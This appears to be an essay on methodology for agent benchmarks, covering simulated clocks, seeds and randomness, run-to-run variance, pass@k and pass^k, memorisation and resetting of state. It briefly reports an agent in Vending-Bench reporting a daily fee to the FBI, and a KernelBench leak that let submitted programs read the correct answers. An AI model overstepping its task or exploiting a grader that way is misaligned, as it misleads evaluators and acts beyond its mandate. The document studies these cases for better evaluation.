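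According to *ARE*, the environment "runs deterministically given a fixed starting state and seed". This holds only if the timing of an action counts as part of the action. The transition function is s' = T(s, a, d), where d is the time the model took to produce action a, and neither the starting state nor the seed fixes d. Suppose an agent needs four model calls to book a cab, and a colleague's message cancelling the meeting arrives after 60 seconds. If each call takes 10 seconds, the agent books at 40 seconds, before the message. If the server is busy and each call takes 20 seconds, the message arrives before the agent books, even though the model has taken the same steps up to that point.

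Meta tested two ways of accounting for the time a model takes to respond. In the default mode, the simulation pauses while the model generates its response, then moves forward by the measured time, excluding time lost to server errors. In the "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model takes to respond.

The choice of mode greatly changed the scores on time-sensitive scenarios. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.1% of these scenarios in the default mode and 26.7% in the instant mode, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed none in the default mode and 34.4% in the instant mode. GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score on the benchmark. With minimal reasoning, it did much worse overall but passed 5.2% of the time-sensitive scenarios in the default mode. The failures at high effort were therefore largely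 due to acting too late.

Meta also ran the scenarios in real time, with no pauses. Scores were lower, mostly because model providers limited the rate of requests, and Meta left these results out as irreproducible. The default mode removes the worst of this variation, but the measured duration still depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. *ARE* counts inference speed among a model's intrinsic properties. That is doubtful, since the same model runs faster on better chips, and a later retest could give a different score without any change to the model.

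Slow responses can also affect other parts of Gaia2. In the scenarios that test resistance to noise, tools fail at random with probability 0.1, and about ten irrelevant events, such as unwanted emails, occur every simulated minute. An agent that takes five minutes therefore faces about 50 distractions, compared with about ten for an agent that takes one minute.

The default mode has a close parallel in robotics. *Roboclock* (2026) saves the state of a simulated robot's surroundings, suspends the physics while the model computes, and then restores the state and advances it by the measured delay. The result therefore reflects the model's measured speed but not the simulator's slowness.

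If a simulated clock counts the tokens (word fragments) a model generates, the delay does not depend on the server. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) convert n generated tokens into a delay of n/64 seconds, so a 640-token response takes ten simulated seconds on any hardware. They compared this clock with a paused clock and with real waiting time on 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a moving snake. The table gives the success rates of two models at high reasoning effort.

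| Clock | Time that passes while the model generates | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | None | 70% | 70% |
| Token | One second per 64 tokens | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | Actual waiting time | 14% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5 completes 20 fewer of the 50 tasks when the clock advances with each token it generates, and another eight fewer when the clock follows real waiting time instead. At this rate of time per token, the amount of thinking lowers the score more than the speed of the service does. Counting less time per token would make the amount of thinking matter less relative to service speed.

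The token clock also restores determinism, because identical outputs contain the same number of tokens and so always lead to the same delays and states. But tokens are an imperfect unit for comparing models, because models divide text into tokens differently. Wen and colleagues, whose games also advance by token count, warn that this may make comparisons between models unfair, and use their games to compare agent designs built on one family of models. Tang and colleagues had to leave two models that don't report token counts out of the comparison of clocks. A token clock also doesn't account for hardware speed, which matters more to somebody choosing a service to book cabs than to somebody studying the model.

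E-Commerce Bench uses fixed tool times, which avoids measuring delays but means that the agent's thinking takes no simulated time. Builders who prefer measured time can record each delay with its action. Replaying both in the world will reproduce that trial exactly, though a new trial with the same actions might turn out differently.

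## Why builders exclude randomness, and the case for keeping it

He and colleagues give three reasons in YC-Bench's documentation for making the simulation deterministic: reproducible comparisons between models, precise debugging, and control over difficulty. The last of these does not require determinism. CEO-Bench is full of chance events, and Chen and colleagues could still make it easier or harder by changing how strongly a simulated competitor reacts. StuLife's builders had a further reason, which was that every task needed a correct answer. The case for excluding randomness therefore rests on four premises:

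- Equal actions should earn equal scores.
- Researchers should be able to replay a failure.
- Builders should be able to compute the correct final state in advance.
- A world without noise needs fewer trials.

All four are reasonable, but a seed secures most of what they ask for without removing chance from the world.

### What a seed already secures

Seeding the world satisfies the first premise, because equal actions then earn equal scores. Keyed draws also give agents the same conditions when they act differently. But the premise has a drawback, because in a world with only one possible history, a foolish risk that succeeds once will earn the same reward in every trial.

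Researchers can replay a failure from the starting state, the seed and a log of the agent's actions, without the model. The original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) simulates a vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had collapsed and reported the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The transcript is enough to find the cause. The agent wrongly believed its orders had arrived, and its attempt to stock the machine failed.

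To find out how often this mistake leads to a breakdown, researchers would have to restore the world to that morning and let the model continue from there, perhaps 20 times. A seeded world allows this if the saved state includes the internal state of the random number generator. A seed would not be enough in Vending-Bench, because GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails and the agent's search tool queries the live web.

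A builder can also know the correct final state of a world that includes chance. Suppose a simulated courier delivers a printer on Tuesday or Wednesday at random, and the agent has to book an installation for the following day. The builder can draw the delivery date before the trial and store the matching answer. A seed works too, as long as nothing the agent does can change the draw. Business simulations don't require the builder to know the correct final state, since they have no single correct one. YC-Bench scores the money in the bank. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues could only estimate "loosely" that the best possible result is about $2.2 billion, some 170 times what the best agent earned.

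The remaining premise is about noise. How strongly it supports excluding randomness depends on how much of the noise comes from the simulated world.

### How much noise the agent adds

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the repair. Almost nothing in this world changes unless the agent changes it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent harnesses at two temperature settings, repeating each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce a new model or method based on a two- or three-point gain from a single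 run, but rerunning the old one could produce a gain of that size.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token, so the ten runs should have been identical, but one model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The runs differed because inference software rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing at the same moment. Setting the temperature to 0 to stabilise results can also change them. In one harness, it lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software work, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

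Small differences grow because each word the model writes depends on the words before it. With DeepSWE-preview in the same harness, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5, or at token 56 when the temperature was 0. In one task, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class of the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one began a plan to search for the class and the other a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

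Other researchers have found the same instability after fixing every seed they could. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), in which language models write programs that imitate small worlds, reports sending the same request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies were three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 reproduced the world exactly. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), eight runs with the same search seed and initial samples scored between 63.3 and 68.3, and scores on 23 of the 120 tasks varied between runs.

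The spread on SWE-bench Verified is about what one would expect if every attempt were partly a coin toss. If an agent had a 34.4% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of

√(0.344 × 0.656 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% in the other harness, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The figure is lower because some tasks are so easy or so hard that their results hardly vary. The formula also shows why the problem is worse for simulated companies and shops. SWE-bench averages the agent's luck over 500 separate tasks, but a year in a simulated shop is one long task, where an early difference can affect everything after it.

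In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, always with seed 42. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The seed fixed the simulated market's random draws, so the runs almost certainly began to diverge because the model wrote something different. Removing chance events from the market altogether would not have made the three results agree.

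### Two ways to summarise repeated trials

An average hides whether an agent is reliable, so researchers also report two other numbers. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task in c of m trials, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

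Suppose an agent passes a task in 7 of 10 trials, and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. All three trials succeed in C(7, 3) = 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. All three fail in only one, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Cubing 0.7 would give 34.3% for pass^3, but that method overestimates the true value on average when there are few trials.

The next table compares two invented agents on ten tasks. The erratic agent passes each task in 7 of 10 trials. The consistent agent always passes seven tasks and never passes the other three.

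| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 70% | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| Consistent agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The erratic agent is better for someone who can check the results and try again, such as a programmer with good tests. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't get three attempts at each payment, so the consistent agent is safer there. Real agents fall between the two. DeepSWE-preview in its stronger harness had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2, a larger coding model, Bjarnason and colleagues found 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

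The choice between these summaries can reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues rank 16 models by their best run of three, a measure similar to pass@3, and GPT-5.6 Sol comes second. If success means finishing with more than the starting $1 million, GPT-5.6 Sol has a pass@3 of 100% but a pass^3 of zero. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only $365,000.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a single number for consistency, the intraclass correlation coefficient:

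ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which arises because some tasks are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between trials of the same task. In the invented example, the erratic agent has an ICC of 0 because all its variation is between trials, and the consistent agent has an ICC of 1.

The tests used up to 64 trials per question, and the questions required web searches and other tools. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance was between trials of the same question. GPT-5 reached 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials for structured tasks but took at least 32 for complex reasoning, far more than the three or five trials usually run in simulated businesses.

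Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it, which seems too strict. If a new model passed all ten tasks in 9 of 10 trials, its average would be 90% and its ICC zero, so it would be clearly more accurate than the consistent agent but have a lower ICC. The ICC also doesn't separate the sources of variation between trials. The agents in their study searched the live web, so the within-question variance includes changes in the world as well as in the agent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly splits the variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model's sampling, both for a single score and for the difference between two models.

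### Comparing two agents

The case for excluding randomness from the world is strongest when researchers compare two agents, since random variation can hide a small difference between them. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts: the agent's true average, the luck of the world (with a standard deviation of 6 points), and the luck of the agent (with a standard deviation of 4 points). Suppose also that a lucky world helps both agents equally.

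If each agent gets its own random world, the difference between their scores contains two draws of each kind of luck, and the variances add up:

2 × (6² + 4²) = 104, so the standard deviation is √104 ≈ 10.2.

If both agents run in the same seeded world, the world's luck is the same for both and cancels out:

2 × 4² = 32, so the standard deviation is √32 ≈ 5.7.

The result would also be 5.7 if the world had no randomness, so for this comparison a shared seed removes as much noise as banning randomness does.

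To detect a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 33 trials per agent in independent worlds, but about 10 in shared ones. Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench cost $265 in model use, so at that price sharing worlds would save about $6,000 per agent. Several trials are still necessary because the agents' own behavior varies from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on SWE-bench Verified, at the median noise level they measured, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 full runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

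Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households where a learning program set the taxes. Sharma ran the simulation with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds. The estimated effect on income per head was close to zero, and its confidence interval was ten times narrower when the analysis paired the runs by seed than when it treated the same 44 runs as independent. For inequality of wealth, only the paired analysis ruled out an effect of zero.

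Pairing won't help as much with language-model agents. Sharma's seeds also fixed the randomness of the learning program, and the paired results had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In the example above, the correlation is 36/52, or 0.69, because no seed controls the agent's own randomness. Pairing can even make comparisons less precise. If a bold agent does better in a boom and a cautious one does better in a slump, their results may be negatively correlated, and the difference between them is then noisier in shared worlds than in independent ones.

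Cost also limits how fully researchers carry out such designs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, describes a protocol that tests every method on the same 300 seeded episodes and repeats each episode with three seeds for the model's sampling, but its main results use 40 episodes and one sampling seed.

### One history is a sample of one

Some worlds suit one agent better than another, although the calculation assumed that a lucky world helps both equally. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 3 points for each agent. It then adds a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points to the difference between two agents. Running 100 trials per agent in a single world reduces the variation from the agents' own luck to about 0.6 points, but the 4.2 points remain because every trial takes place in the same world. A true difference of 5 points across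 worlds could easily look like 1 point or 9, and more trials in that world would not correct the error.

For example, a careful agent and a careless one might each run the same simulated shop for a year. The careful agent pays $300 to keep a second supplier available, while the careless one relies on a single supplier. The main supplier has a 20% chance of failing, which would cost the careless agent $2,500. That is an average loss of $500, so paying the $300 is the better policy.

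If the builder draws one history and uses it for every trial, there is an 80% chance that it contains no supplier failure. In that case, the careless agent wins by $300 however often researchers repeat the test. With five independently drawn histories, there is still about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none contains a failure.

A builder could instead script the failure. The test would then reliably penalize the careless agent, but it would also reward an agent that paid $2,000 for the same protection, which is more than the protection is worth at the true odds. A scripted crisis is a good test of whether an agent can cope with it, but it can't show whether the agent prepares sensibly for events that may never happen.

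The same reasoning settles how to spend a limited number of trials. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average over n tasks with T trials each as σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT). Since the total number of trials, nT, is fixed by the budget, the way to reduce the variance is to use more tasks with fewer trials each. Different worlds can take the place of different tasks. With the standard deviations of 6 and 4 from above and a budget of 12 trials, the average score of one agent has the following uncertainty:

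| Design | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 worlds, 1 trial each | 36/12 + 16/12 = 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 worlds, 4 trials each | 36/3 + 16/12 = 13.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 world, 12 trials | 36/1 + 16/12 = 37.3 | 6.1 |

CEO-Bench runs three trials in one world, while YC-Bench runs one trial in each of three worlds. YC-Bench's design gives a better estimate of how a model does across worlds, but it can't separate chance in the world from chance in the agent's behaviour. CEO-Bench shows how much a model's results vary in one market, but not whether the ranking would hold in another. A simple program with fixed rules earned the top score on CEO-Bench, $15.8 million, beating every model. Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by searching over many combinations. If they also used seed 42 for that search, they tuned the program on the same history they used to score it.

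### Memorised worlds and the Atari precedent

The other main danger of a deterministic world is that an agent can practise on a fixed history. Researchers encountered this problem years before language-model agents. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games that many laboratories used to test learning programs. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same joystick movements always produced the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of movements and repeating it.

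Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrate this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It learns no general way of playing. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

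With their remedy, "sticky actions", the game has a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of the one the program just chose. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, while a program that reacts to the screen can correct itself a moment later. The table shows average scores after training on 50 million frames, and includes DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen image, for comparison.

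| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute beats DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it loses most of its score in every game, while DQN loses at most 11%. This randomness therefore penalised memorisation without making the games much harder for other agents, as its designers intended.

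Machado and colleagues also considered starting each game from a randomly chosen state and keeping the rules deterministic, but rejected this because everything after the start remains predictable and programs like the Brute still do well. This objection applies to YC-Bench, where a seed determines the starting world and fixed rules determine the rest. The objection is weaker when there are more starting worlds, because an agent can memorise three but not a new one for every test. Randomness during a trial also prevents memorisation only if it differs between trials, since an agent could learn the sequence that sticky actions produce with one fixed seed.

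Language-model agents don't normally get millions of frames of practice, so the Atari result doesn't transfer directly. But they can still learn a fixed world if a developer trains them on a public simulator or if published transcripts end up in their training data. Chen and colleagues have released every trajectory from their experiments on seed 42. These are useful to researchers, but a future model trained on them could also learn that market in detail. The YC-Bench paper (He et al.) describes the benchmark as "immune to pretraining contamination". That was reasonable for the models tested, but the code is now public, and the project's instructions specify seeds 1, 2 and 3. A model that had learned which clients inflate their contracts in those three worlds could avoid the benchmark's main trap without inferring anything.

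The simplest protection is a set of secret seeds that testers replace from time to time. StuLife can't do this because it has only one campus, which helps explain why its builders plan to add random outcomes. Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's last action, would be a poor choice for office software if copied literally, because a repeat might pay a supplier twice. Varying delivery times or demand would serve the same purpose and be more realistic.

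### YC-Bench and Vending-Bench

These two simulated businesses have made opposite choices. Chance plays a large part in YC-Bench before the agent's first move, although its builders describe it as deterministic. A seeded random number generator creates the employees' skills and the contracts on the market. In the default settings of He and colleagues, a contract's basic reward lies between $2,000 and $12,000. Once the agent starts, the transition function is deterministic, and the builders leave random outside events to future work.

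According to the documentation, every run with the same seed gives identical results. That holds only if the agent takes the same actions and the benchmark version is the same. The documentation describes ten employees whose skills the agent can't see, while the April 2026 paper describes eight whose productivity the agent can look up.

The original Vending-Bench has randomness throughout each trial. GPT-4o sets each product's normal price, basic sales and sensitivity to price, and the program stores these values. Every day, the program adjusts the basic sales for price, weekday, month, weather and product variety, then adds random noise. GPT-4o also writes the suppliers' replies, using information from a live web search. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, adds late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business or try to cheat the agent, and customers who demand refunds.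 Its agents can still search the internet, so unless Andon Labs stores the search results, two models tested months apart may get different information.

| | YC-Bench | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before the first action | Employees and contracts, from a seed | Product values from GPT-4o | Not specified |
| Chance during the trial | None from the rules | Noise in sales, suppliers' replies, web results | Web results; probably delays, supplier failures and refund demands |
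| Trials per model | One on each of 3 seeds | 5 | 5 |

Repeated runs were essential to understanding the original results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218 from a starting balance of $500, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. It made a profit in three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four of five but averaged only $907. Much of this variation probably came from the agents. The breakdowns that Backlund and Petersson describe were not caused by unusually bad sales, and usually began when an agent expected its goods in the morning but they arrived later in the day. A completely deterministic vending machine with the same delivery schedule could have produced the same failures.

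The current leaderboards list average final funds from a start of $200,000 for YC-Bench, and average bank balances after a year from a start of $500 for Vending-Bench 2.

| Rank | YC-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6: $1.27 million | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| 2 | GLM-5: $1.21 million | Claude Opus 5: $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| 3 | GPT-5.4: $1.00 million | Claude Opus 4.7: $10,937 ± $1,181 |
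| 4 | Kimi-K2.5: $409,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash: $394,000 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 ± $1,604 |

YC-Bench's entries date from the spring of 2026 and don't include the newer models on the other list. Its rules are deterministic, but the order of its top two models is still unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 finished one seed with $750,000, so its other two runs must have averaged about $1.53 million. With only three runs and such a wide spread, the standard error of its average is at least $260,000, more than four times its lead over GLM-5. The larger gap between the top three and the rest is more convincing, since He and colleagues found similar relative results on all three seeds.

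Even the outcomes that He and colleagues report differ between their paper and the project's website. In the paper, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 each went bankrupt in two of three runs, but the website gives one of three for all four. Reruns, a change in the benchmark or a mistake could explain the difference. The team could use the saved databases and action logs to find out which figure is right, and a repeatable world is most useful for this kind of check.

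The $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 is far too small to rank them. GPT-6 Astra leads by about $4,300, but how secure that lead is depends on what the unlabelled ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations over the five runs, the lead is roughly four standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. If they are standard errors, the lead is less than two standard errors, and Andon Labs would need more runs to be confident of it. Using the same set of random seeds for every model's deliveries, refunds and sales noise could make those runs more informative without removing bad luck from the simulation.

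## Persistent state: what the world remembers and when it is reset

Giving two agents the same seed makes for a fair comparison only if they also start from the same state. In a simulated shop, the comparison is unfair if the second agent starts with the shelves as the first left them, even if deliveries and demand are identical. Within a trial, however, the shelves have to stay as the agent left them, or the simulation couldn't test how well it runs a shop over a year. Builders therefore have to decide which changes persist and when to reset them.

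### How far state carries over

Nearly every simulated world keeps its state within a task. In the calendar example, after the agent moves the budget review to Wednesday, its next request for Wednesday's events has to include the review. Agents in *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) order experiments from simulated copies of real laboratories, and a program writes a session record after every request, so a sample the agent has used up stays used up.

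Some benchmarks also carry state from one task to the next, as StuLife does with its campus. In *DeliverBench* (2026), the agent works through a professional project, such as a company refinancing, in a single workspace. Early data and assumptions constrain later calculations and documents. Simulated clients and reviewers respond to what the agent submits, and it may then have to revise earlier work and everything that depends on it. The main argument for such designs is realism. Software teams have to extend an existing codebase without breaking what already works, as Deng and Chen point out in *EvoClaw*, while most benchmarks test isolated tasks.

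Leakage is a fault in which state carries over from one trial to the next. If nobody restores the calendar after the first trial, event 17 is already on Wednesday at 15:00 when the second begins, and an agent that does nothing scores 1, a false pass. If the first agent had deleted Ben's site visit, every later agent would score 0 for a deletion it didn't make. Zhu and colleagues give a real case from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for graphics processors. The test left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could get them by reading past the end of its own data.

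Leakage also makes the statistics of repeated trials unreliable. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k are based on independent trials of a task, but if changes left by one failed trial make the next four fail, one failure is counted five times.

Zhu and colleagues advise builders to clear all old data and state before each new task, so that the tasks stay independent. Taken literally, this would rule out StuLife and DeliverBench. The advice makes better sense if builders clear the state before each unit they treat as independent, which may be one calendar request or a whole university term.

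### The world's state and the agent's memory

As in StuLife, an agent can forget what a persistent world still holds. For example, an agent might book a hotel room in March, and its harness might cut the booking from the conversation by May. The reservation is still in the database, but if the agent doesn't check, it may book a second room, leaving both in the final state. An agent can also rely on outdated notes, for instance when they put a meeting on Tuesday and a colleague has since moved it.

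One way to tell the world's state from the agent's memory is to imagine replacing the agent halfway through a run. State that the new agent would still find is part of the world, and the rest is memory. A reminder in StuLife's calendar is therefore part of the world, even though the agent wrote it for itself. A private notebook in the agent harness is memory, and wiping the world's database does not erase it. Testers have to reset both the world and the memory, or deliberately keep one.

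| | Agent's memory wiped between tasks | Agent's memory kept between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| World reset between tasks | STATE-Bench without a memory system | STATE-Bench with a memory system |
| World carried over between tasks | StuLife's default protocol | StuLife's human participants |

Microsoft released STATE-Bench in May 2026 to measure how much a memory system helps an agent. It has 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping, each with its own database of bookings, orders or carts. A language model plays the customer, following rules written for that task, and adds about 1% to the variance of the results. Developers plug in a memory system and compare the results with a baseline that has none. Each task starts from the same records with or without the memory system, so differences beyond chance come from the memory.

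Most memory benchmarks test retrieval, for example of a name from 50 turns earlier, but Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* argues that support agents usually fail because they get the procedure wrong, by skipping a policy check or misusing a tool. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents get better at whole tasks with experience. Testers run each task five times and report the average completion rate, the share of tasks completed in all five runs (pass^5), the cost per task and a rating of how well the agent treated the customer. Without memory, GPT-5.1 reliably completed fewer than half the tasks, and it passed only about 30% of travel tasks in all five runs.

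Microsoft believes that memory can reduce this inconsistency, but the baseline results don't show this. GPT-5.1 had the same tools and records in all five runs of a task, so forgetting something from an earlier task can't explain why it passed some runs and failed others. A note on which procedure worked last time might still make it more consistent. Microsoft (2026) later reported that its own procedural memory, which stores ways of doing things, improved results on STATE-Bench and τ-bench by about 5%. This gain is small compared with the inconsistency that remains.

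Testers also have to decide whether to clear the agent's memory between the five runs. If the agent can read its notes from run 1 during run 2, the second run is a retry with hints, and pass^5 no longer measures consistency.

### Copies, checkpoints and cleaning up

The most reliable way to reset the world is for the task controller to make a fresh copy of the starting state before each trial and have the agent work only on that copy. The builder stores the starting state once, as a database file, a machine snapshot, or a seed from which a program can rebuild it. A script that reverses the agent's changes is a poor substitute because it misses any change its author didn't foresee. Separate copies also let testers run many trials at the same time without interference.

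The copy has to include everything the agent can change, which may be stored in several places. For web tasks, the graders in *OS-Omni* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, check login sessions, submitted forms, shopping carts, orders, bookmarks, tabs, browsing history, downloads and local storage. A tester who restores the shop's database but not the browser may leave the last agent's cart in place. *OS-Omni* keeps the state of online services under its own control. Resets also require this control, because a tester can't restore somebody else's website.

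Long trials also need checkpoints, which are copies of the state saved partway through. Suppose the connection to the model's provider drops once in every 1,000 calls on average. A ten-call trial will nearly always finish without interruption, but a 2,000-call trial will do so only 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). If each interruption meant starting again, the tester would need more than seven attempts, on average, to complete one such trial. To resume from a checkpoint, the tester has to restore the world's records, the clock, the random number generator's state, the agent's conversation and notes, and its remaining budget.

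Restarting is acceptable when trials are short. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), where agents build simulations of living tissue, the median run took 70 minutes with one model and 44 with the other. When the infrastructure failed, the researchers reran the trial with an empty workspace and the full four-hour budget. Time-outs, invalid files and failed simulations counted as results. Testers need to decide which failures justify a rerun before they see any scores, because otherwise they could blame the infrastructure for disappointing trials and rerun only those. In *SlowLab*, which simulates a greenhouse over a year, Ding and Feng (2026) instead resumed seven interrupted attempts from where each had stopped and kept the failed attempts on record.

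After a trial, the task controller should save the final state and the transcript for grading before it deletes the copy. It also has to stop background processes and clear caches and memory, and KernelBench got this step wrong. Each trial still needs a fresh copy, because a trial that crashes may never reach the cleanup code. The task controller can easily check that the reset worked by hashing the world just before the agent's first action and comparing the result with the hash of the stored starting state.

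### Why one mistake can cost so much

Even with perfect resets, persistence makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a trial has 50 dependent steps, and the agent gets each one right with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The chance that it finishes without a mistake is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364,

so only about 36% of trials finish clean. To finish 90% of its trials clean, the agent would need to get 99.8% of steps right.

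Suppose also that the first mistake makes all the later steps impossible. The average number of steps completed is then

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵⁰ = 31.2,

or 62% of the 50. The next table gives the same calculation for two more reliable agents.

| Success rate on isolated steps | Average share of the 50 steps completed | Trials with all 50 completed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 62% | 36% |
| 99% | 78% | 61% |
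| 99.9% | 97% | 95% |

A builder could truthfully publish 98%, 62% or 36% as the score of the first agent.

The independence assumption is doubtful, and actual results can be higher or lower than these figures. Mistakes may cluster in a few bad trials. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in nine trials out of ten and about 81% in the tenth, it still averages 98% but finishes 86% of its trials without a mistake. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes has an effective success rate of 99% per step. But a mistake can also make later steps harder, and an agent confused by its own errors may make more.

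Task order also matters when each task depends on the ones before it. If an agent fails the tenth of 50 such tasks, researchers can't tell how it would have done on the remaining 40. Early tasks therefore count far more than late ones, even if the builders didn't intend this.

### Partial credit, correct checkpoints and double scores

The usual remedy is to score the subtasks. DeliverBench saves the agent's submission at the end of every subtask to show how far a project got before it went wrong. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which has 46 command-line tasks, reports the average reward and the share of tasks with a reward of at least 0.95.

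Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that never started, but it also rewards work that may be useless to the client. A correctly booked flight is of little use if the agent registered its client for the conference in the wrong week. OS-Omni gives no credit for intermediate handoffs between applications, and its graders check only the files and records the user needs at the end. Subtasks still depend on each other under partial credit, since an agent can't earn points for work that an earlier mistake has made impossible.

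*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many change requests in a row a coding agent can handle before it fails, with 100 requests per session. If sessions had no upper limit, an agent that handles each request correctly 98% of the time would average a streak of 0.98/0.02 = 49 requests, and one that does so 99% of the time would average 99. The measure therefore magnifies small differences between reliable agents. But it doesn't count anything after the first failure, so an agent that fails on the third request scores 2 even if it handles all the others correctly.

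Researchers can instead start each later task from a correct checkpoint, so that earlier mistakes don't affect it. This measures each task fairly, but no longer tests whether the agent can recover from its mistakes or work with the results of its earlier decisions. Researchers also need a correct starting state for each later task. If the earlier tasks have several good solutions, that state may differ from the one the agent would have produced, and the agent may perform worse in it.

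A correct starting point may also help less than one would hope. Chen (2026), in *Take It From Here*, tested six combinations of model and harness on taking over software projects. The agents received a project in its current condition, the history of earlier requests and a new request. They had to work out which requirements still applied and then make the change. On average, they completed 4.95% of 37 changes, and 8.11% when Chen supplied the correct list of requirements. Across all 222 attempts (6 × 37), that is 11 successes without the list and 18 with it. Even with the list, the agents' code passed the tests of the new request only 9% of the time, though it passed 91% of the regression tests, which check that old functions still work. Most of the difficulty was in changing the project, which better information about earlier requests couldn't solve.

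The most informative remedy is to report both isolated and continuous scores. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects, reporting the success rate on isolated subtasks, the average number completed in a row, and the success rate on only those subtasks the robot attempted within a sequence. If the isolated and attempted rates match, the poor results on long sequences are due only to failures compounding across subtasks. If the attempted rate is lower, something about the sequence makes the same subtask harder, perhaps where the robot left a cup.

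A weakness of this comparison is that only trials that have gone well reach the late subtasks. Researchers have to compare the same subtasks in both conditions, or a sequence that begins with easy ones will look better than it is. They also have to run two sets of trials, which is a serious burden when one trial takes thousands of steps.

### HandsOffBench: subtasks in isolation and in projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) made this comparison for everyday projects. Its 32 projects come from people with varied backgrounds. The agent works in a simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep their own state, and places to run code. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later stages use the agent's earlier decisions, the values it computed and the files it made.

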